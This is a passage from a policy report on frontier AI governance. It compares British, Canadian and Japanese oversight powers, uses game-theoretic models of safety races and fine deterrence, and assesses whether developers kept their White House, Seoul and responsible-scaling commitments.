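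Other governments and companies can learn from these published results about dangers they might otherwise miss. The results also show that AISI gets serious access to models, because it could not have found these problems by reading developers' reports. But the public cannot know how many models AISI did not see, or how often companies launched a model before AISI had finished testing it.

AISI cannot require developers to give it access. If it found that a model could disable hospital networks and the developer disagreed, AISI could warn ministers, who could ask the company to wait. Neither AISI nor the ministers could order a delay based on AISI's findings alone.

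The US government could also interrupt the institute's work. On its face, the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered AISI's British staff, even though AISI had helped to test Fable. The Cabinet Office says AISI's current tests of the latest models followed work with both the developers and the US government, so Britain needs the goodwill of both.

### Powers through a cybersecurity bill

Pressure for stronger powers grew during 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. On 19 October the UK government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

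In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. If an energy company relied on an AI model, for example, the government could bring the model's developer under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith objects that ministers introduced such broad powers late, leaving Parliament little time to examine them.

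Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest official aim for the amendment, which is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The government would still have to consult industry and set out the actual duties in secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the powers depend on a link to an essential service. A new model that no hospital or power company uses yet might not have one, so the bill would be an uncertain way to examine models before release.

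### Would a law cost Britain its access?

The British government's main argument against a frontier AI law is that developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this warning in a BBC interview on 6 December (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

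This fear is plausible. AISI's testers are useful to developers partly because the institute cannot punish them, and a company may share an embarrassing result more readily with an adviser than with a regulator. But if Britain avoided legislation for this reason, its access would depend on not asking for too much, and companies would have a reason to threaten withdrawal whenever Parliament considered a law, whether or not they meant it.

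*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the strongest case for legislation. The committee praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. The MPs found ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, require incident reports and stop a release. They also found weak controls on how companies use models internally before launch. A law that begins at the point of sale would not cover this use.

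The committee accepts that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replied to the government that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The AI Act works on the same principle, but Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so developers could more credibly threaten to withhold a model from Britain. The committee also called for an international convention on AI safety, so it and the government disagree mostly about whether Britain should act before other countries do.

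### The international network of institutes

The United States and Japan followed AISI's example within months by setting up their own institutes, and Canada did the same in 2024. An international network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part through the EU's AI Office.

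The members compare methods and run tests together. In one early exercise they tested models in ten languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese or Swahili. They have also tested AI agents. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can look for the cause in the wording of the questions, the tools they gave the model or the way they scored its answers. Agreeing on these details would make it easier for one government to rely on another's evaluation.

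The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, originally named for "AI safety institutes", has no authority over developers. Membership does not entitle one institute to use another's access to a model, since each developer decides who gets access and on what terms. Japan and Canada can learn British testing methods through the network without seeing the models that the UK's AISI can access.

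### Canada's failed Act

Canada came closer than Britain to passing an AI law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, a bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever was higher.

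The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so neither companies nor the public could tell what it would cover. Critics objected that the government had not consulted the public before introducing it, and that the official enforcing it would work under the industry minister, whose job includes promoting the industry. ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill, and in 2023 the government proposed amendments to add duties for general-purpose AI. A parliamentary committee was still reviewing the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, which ended the bill.

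Mark Carney's government did not revive the Act. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should focus on the economic benefits. He also argued that Canadian rules would achieve little if the United States and China refused to accept similar limits.

### The voluntary code of 2023

Canada published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 published its own. The government intended the code to apply only until Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act took effect. That bill never became law, so the code became Canada's main instrument for governing frontier developers.

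The code covers accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and reliability. For example, developers of systems open to the public should have outside auditors examine them before release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and describe the types of data used for training. Companies that run the systems should keep records of reported incidents.

By early 2025 more than 40 organisations had signed Canada's voluntary code, including Cohere, BlackBerry, IBM and Telus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. Many of the signatories use or sell AI without developing frontier models, so the code's most demanding commitments are meant for companies that have not signed it.

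The Canadian government publishes the names of the code's signatories but does not check whether they follow it. They do not have to file regular reports, and the code sets no penalty for a company that skips the outside audit. Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, still thought the code went too far and refused to support it, saying that Canada needed builders more than referees.

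### Ottawa's present plans

In June 2026, the Canadian government published a 50-page national AI strategy. Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The government also introduced Bill C-34 that month, which would give companies that offer AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly.

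Two safety advocates cautiously welcomed the bill (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said its effect would depend heavily on details still to come. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted stronger action on chatbots that flatter their users. In September, Solomon promised a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

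These plans could make Canada stricter about products people already use, but a duty concerning chatbots would not necessarily give the government information about a model still in training or one that a company uses only internally. Solomon has emphasised diplomacy on frontier risks, and in September he described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). In November he voiced concern about the frontier of AI and called Canadians' safety the government's top priority (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, 2026).

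That month Canada also signed the Paris declaration, although it has no national authority that could oversee frontier developers as the declaration calls for. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, mainly conducts and funds research. Canada's October agreement with Britain may help it learn more about new models, but any shared information would depend on what developers had allowed Britain's AISI to see and pass on.

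### What each government can learn and compel

The table leaves aside general powers under privacy, criminal and national security law.

| | What it can learn about an unreleased model | What it can compel from a frontier developer | What its proposals could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | What developers agree to share with officials or its institute | Nothing backed by a penalty | Safety measures, reports and inspections for advanced services used in Japan |
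| United Kingdom | Results of AISI's own tests, if the developer gives access | No access, testing or delay | Inspections and tests of developers that supply essential services |
| Canada | What developers and partner governments agree to share | No access, testing or delay | A duty to act responsibly for chatbot companies |

Of the three countries, Britain learns by far the most about frontier models, although it has no more power over developers than Canada. Its AI Security Institute has skilled staff, agreements with the leading companies and several years of practice, which a new law could not quickly create. A government with strong legal powers but few testers might receive thousands of pages from a developer and miss the important result.

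Japan could soon have the clearest legal powers of the three countries, but its proposed duties apply to services that people in Japan already use. These duties would help officials investigate a dangerous model after launch and order better safeguards. If a model had not yet reached Japanese users, the government would probably still have to ask the developer to cooperate. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider's duty to notify the European Commission can begin during training.

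## Why would a government choose a binding law or a voluntary code?

A voluntary code is easier to write, to revise and to agree on with other countries, and it can draw on knowledge that only developers have. A binding law covers companies that would never sign a code, and it can make skimping on safety unprofitable even when a rival does it. How much these advantages of a law matter depends on how strongly competition pushes companies to skimp and whether anyone would catch them. Governments can also combine the two, by backing a code with law or threatening to legislate if companies ignore it.

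### What a voluntary code does better

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) begin with the advantages of hard law but emphasise that governments and companies often prefer softer forms. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives some reasons. Hard law restricts governments' freedom and sovereignty, adapts slowly, and suits a diverse group of countries less well. Softer arrangements leave time to learn but put less pressure on the parties to comply.

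A voluntary code can be much faster to introduce and revise than a binding law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no rules for general-purpose models. Rules for those models began to apply four years later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

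A company can weaken a voluntary promise as quickly as it can improve one. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. A legislature would have needed months or years to repeal the same rule, and opponents could have fought the repeal in public.

Developers also know things that lawmakers don't, but they are often unsure how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic (2026) had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its newer models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. If a parliament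 had written the 2023 tests into law, companies might still have to run them after they stopped being informative.

A law does not have to contain the tests, though. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends deciding separately how specific to make legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A statute could require adequate testing, and a regulator or standards body could specify and update the methods. But a broad duty, such as the one in Article 55 of the AI Act, is harder to enforce.

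Soft law also makes international agreement easier, although G7 members could agree on the Hiroshima Code partly because it commits them to little. A government with a large market can instead set its own conditions for foreign companies that sell there.

### How competition rewards cutting corners

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who increasingly think progress may have to slow but would lose too much by slowing down alone. A small example shows why. Companies A and B are about to release rival models, and each can finish its safety tests or skip some to launch sooner. The numbers are invented units of profit, with company A's first.

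| | B finishes its tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips tests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B finishes its tests, A gets 4 by skipping its own and 3 by finishing them. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by finishing. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. When both skip, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would have had by finishing, because neither gains a lead and both run a greater risk of an accident. A voluntary code doesn't change these numbers, so each company would still gain by breaking it even if both had signed it sincerely.

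If a law sets a fine of 3 for skipping tests and inspectors catch half of all offenders, skipping them costs an average of 1.5 in fines.

| | B finishes its tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A skips tests** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Finishing the tests is now the better choice whatever the other company does. If the fine stayed the same but inspectors caught only a quarter of offenders, the average cost would fall to 0.75 and skipping them would again be the better choice.

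Credible inspection can work without a fine if customers care about the result. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which companies that ignore safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts their product. We can add this risk to the first table, assuming that one company's exposure does not affect the other's profit. With a 60 percent chance of exposure, skipping earns 1.6 on average against a careful rival and 0.8 against a careless one, so finishing is always better. With a 40 percent chance, skipping earns 2.4 and 1.2, and each company does best by copying the other.

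Game theorists call this last situation a stag hunt, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses it to describe the adoption of safe practices. A voluntary code could work well here because each company would keep its promise if it trusted the other to do the same, so published audits might be enough. The case for a fine is much stronger if the first table is more accurate.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Not all of them behaved like the companies in the first table. A code that the leading companies sign may therefore miss the companies most tempted to cut corners.

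### Can rivals restrain themselves?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete to build AI that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each counts only part of the danger it adds while keeping the full benefit of getting ahead. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when they race. A common rule that sets the best pace for the three together cuts it to 6 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow a little too, and the chance falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves.

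Gan took the assumption of 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25 percent instead, the common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 percent, but the reduction is much smaller. The direction of the result is therefore more informative than its size.

Gan's model also suggests a limit to what hard law can achieve. If every company had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies would race faster and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. The AI Act requires tests and safeguards but does not limit how fast a company develops its models, so on Gan's assumptions much of the race would continue.

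In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about companies without a regulator. In their model, two companies fear a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable, because each company wants to protect its future profits.

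The two models differ mainly in whether companies can respond to each other. In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, so a company that abandons restraint soon loses its advantage. Real developers can react to a rival's release but usually can't see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

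A fairly modest law might therefore help by making companies disclose what their internal models can do. California's reports on internal use go to the state, so they may do little to reassure competitors. Restraint of this kind also needs no agreement between companies, which matters in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the chatbot subscribers suing the four developers object to a joint slowdown but not to companies slowing down individually.

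*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases several risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the payoff from skipping tests may be lower than 4. But this will affect a company's decisions only if the company believes it, and Anthropic's explanation is closer to the first table. It attributed its February change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

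In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among them. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation, with compulsory technical testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. A rule can reduce dangerous competition and still favour the companies that can most easily afford to comply, so lawmakers have reason to be careful even with sincere requests.

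### Companies that stay out, and claims nobody can check

Voluntary governance also creates "a floor that binds only the signatories", according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI. Staying out can even be profitable, because companies can enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership without joining, as Nash notes in a study of the environmental codes of US trade associations. If a code makes the public trust AI developers more, those who never signed it gain some of that trust.

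Joining a voluntary code may mean little if nobody checks compliance. The US chemical industry set up a code called Responsible Care in 1989 to repair its reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether such a scheme could improve companies' behaviour through shared norms alone. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also found collective action problems in Responsible Care. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so they may find it easier to watch one another. But outsiders can measure pollution more easily than they can detect a skipped model evaluation.

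Independent auditors would help by checking whether companies follow a voluntary code, as supporters of codes can argue, but an auditor can't examine a company that refuses to hire one. *Beyond Training* also points out that companies' assurances need a trusted third party to give them meaning, which pure self-regulation lacks.

### When does a fine deter?

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) explains that a company that cares only about money will break a rule if the expected profit exceeds the expected fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

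Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could launch earlier and earn an extra $200 million by skipping required tests. The table compares the AI Act, with a maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, California's law, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, and a voluntary code. The extra earnings and the chances of detection are assumptions, and any fine is assumed to be the legal maximum.

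| Fine | Expected cost at a 5% chance | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Cost if detection is certain | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover: $1.5 billion | $75 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion | About 13% |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | No chance is high enough |

Suppose a company saves $200 million by skipping the tests. If it faces a 5 percent chance of a $1.5 billion fine, it still gains $125 million on average. If the chance is 20 percent, it loses $100 million on average. A fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter the company even if detection were certain, unless it committed about 200 separate violations.

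The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If launching early were worth $2 billion, even a certain EU fine would be too small to deter the company. A fine also deters less when it is paid later. If the company paid four years later and discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, $1.5 billion would be worth about $1 billion at the time of the decision, and the required chance of detection would rise from 13 to about 20 percent. The European Commission also would not always impose the maximum, because under Article 101, fines must be "proportionate" as well as "dissuasive".

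Skilled inspectors and legal penalties therefore need each other, and Britain's AI Security Institute has only the inspectors.

A company caught breaking the rules may be fined, lose customers or have to withdraw its model. Withdrawing the model could cost more than the fine, and a company can lose customers even under a voluntary code. Some companies break rules because they misunderstand them, so they may need guidance more than threats of punishment.

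*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs and heavy penalties together encourage companies to obey the letter of the AI Act while avoiding as much of its burden as possible. For instance, a developer might keep a model's training computation just under the Act's threshold. Giving regulators more discretion makes such avoidance harder, but also makes the law less predictable for honest companies.

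### Codes backed by law

Co-regulation combines a legal duty with a code that companies help to write. The legislature sets the duty and the penalty, the code supplies the details, and a public authority decides whether the code is adequate. The AI Act uses this approach for general-purpose models. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and the Commission can write common rules itself if no adequate code is ready in time.

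In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that their proposal had no sanctions at first. The final Act kept the idea of codes but added fines for breaching the underlying duties. The three largest EU members therefore started out closer to the G7's voluntary approach than to the final Act.

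Co-regulation keeps some of the advantages of soft law. Experts drafted the Code of Practice in less than a year, with repeated advice from developers, and they can revise it without amending the Act. But co-regulation makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the result. If the Code's testing commitments prove too weak, the experts, the companies that signed it and the authorities that approved it can blame one another.

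*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a different mix, in which governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators could attract technical talent that governments struggle to hire. Governments would still need to supervise these regulators closely, since companies might choose the most lenient one.

### Codes that companies follow to avoid a law

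A voluntary code can also work because companies fear a more costly law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model agreements in which the threat of legislation persuades polluters to take part. Suppose a law would cost an AI developer $100 million a year, and the company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will pass. The company would accept an agreement that cost it up to $40 million a year if the agreement removed the threat. If the chance fell to 10 percent, it would accept a cost of only up to $10 million a year.

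When a government threatens to regulate a whole industry, each company would like the others to do the work of avoiding regulation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that some companies still have an incentive to join a voluntary agreement while others free-ride. Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, one free-rider could account for a large share of the risk.

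Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models industry and environmental lobbies that compete to influence the legislature, and still finds that the resulting agreement improves welfare. But companies may also do just enough to make a law look unnecessary, so that the government settles for less than it could have had.

The threat of a binding law gives developers more reason to cooperate voluntarily in some countries than in others. Japan's planned penalties give them a reason to cooperate now. The British government has promised a frontier AI law since 2024 but has not introduced a bill, so developers probably take the threat much less seriously. In the United States, the White House's proposal to override state laws would weaken the threat of state regulation unless Congress replaced those laws with equally strict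 federal rules.

### What evidence could test these theories

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible codes keep up with new dangers | Companies add safeguards soon after new capabilities appear | Most revisions loosen costly promises |
| Competition wears pledges down | Companies loosen pledges after a rival does, or when they fall behind | Companies keep costly pledges while rivals drop theirs |
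| Shared danger produces restraint | Companies slow down as the risk grows, especially if they can see each other's progress | Companies speed up despite a clear common danger |
| Fines deter | Companies do more once a regulator can investigate and fine them | Companies that face no fines do just as much |
| The threat of a law makes codes work | Promises get stronger as a bill advances and weaker when it fails | Promises do not follow the bill's chances |

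Comparing countries is a poor test of whether a binding law changes what developers do, because a developer may use the same safety framework everywhere. A company that tests its models carefully in Britain may be doing so because of EU law. A better test is to compare the same company before and after August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, or to look at duties that exist in only one place. Even so, a company might add safeguards around that date because its models have improved or public concern has changed.

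## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to publish documents, but have a weaker record on promises about security and restraint. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published a safety framework by March 2025. Four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous. Outsiders can usually see only what a company chooses to publish, so there is much better evidence on disclosure than on conduct.

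### What companies promised the White House in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models through internal and external red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
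- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand it

The White House commitments applied only to future models and were to last until regulation covered the same issues. For the companies that signed in July, they covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a new but weaker model was exempt. The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept the commitments.

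### How well sixteen companies did

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three: whether the company secures the weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can access them. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

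The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74 percent. The other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

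| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recognising AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is somewhat misleading, because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and most of those still got the points. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

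The study's average score for the security of model weights is 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. The difference matches a discrepancy in Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and 100 percent in the score table. Weight security comes last with either average. Companies may keep their defences secret so as not to help thieves, so a low score doesn't prove that they protect their models badly.

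The low score for rewards is harder to excuse. Eight companies scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. A reward can only encourage reports if outsiders know about it, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't offer it.

Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws, without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each commitment, though they did not treat the page as proof.

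A low score can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. A high score can mean little when the promise was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether signing changed what the companies did.

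### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model" whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

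Developers had been slow to keep an earlier summit promise. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute this access. Anthropic and OpenAI had given it access by the end of 2024.

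Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. The table combines the list of signatories with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Framework | Signed in Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
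| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Most of the new frameworks appeared close to the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of them in 2025, so at least seven seem to have come out in the first three months of that year. One of these, xAI's, was still a draft.

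The other eight companies missed the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight without a framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A separate comparison by the institute lists Z.ai's framework as published, so the company's status is unclear.

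### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet the deadline with a document that promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and decide who is responsible.

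Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent; the median was 18 percent. A company that copied from its competitors the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the gap therefore has little to do with what is technically possible. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without a measurable test, or promised only to "consider" major steps like pausing development.

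This wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but many of the frameworks do not allow that. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised to explain such changes.

The study holds companies to a demanding standard drawn from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. It scores what companies wrote, so a careless company would outscore a careful one if its framework were more detailed. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which advocates better risk management, but they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others could check them.

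### Pledges to stop

The promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous could burden a developer far more than the promise to publish a framework. The best-documented case of a company retreating from it is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protections.

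Anthropic's new policy ties its safeguards much more prominently to what its rivals do. The old policy set strict future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if its rivals did not follow. The new one starts from a lower level, and Anthropic will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by hostile states used to be one of Anthropic's own commitments and is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

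Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the policy change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

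*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that developers' safety promises are worthless.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to "Critical", the company's highest danger level, for cyber capabilities. New monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the computation required. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

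OpenAI gave Astra the most serious label in its framework and said that the product therefore needed stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that the framework worked, because the company applied that label to its own product and accepted extra costs. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at about the same time, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it kept to the original rules.

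The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In late September, the company took a stricter position on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on the framework to put this into practice.

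The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for rivals' actions, so a company that went ahead with such a model because of its rivals would break it. A company that only rewrites its policy can point to the clause that allows changes. Anthropic also published its reasons, as that clause requires.

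### Is transparency getting better or worse?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their use. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, the index's first edition, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

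The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, as well as new indicators, such as those on how companies acquire data and monitor use. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company could therefore lose points without having become more secretive, though declining to write a report itself reduces transparency.

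Comparing only the companies scored in both editions avoids the problem of new entrants. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators could easily explain losses of 2 to 6 points, but probably not all of the losses at Mistral and Meta. In a few cases, companies clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it later stopped.

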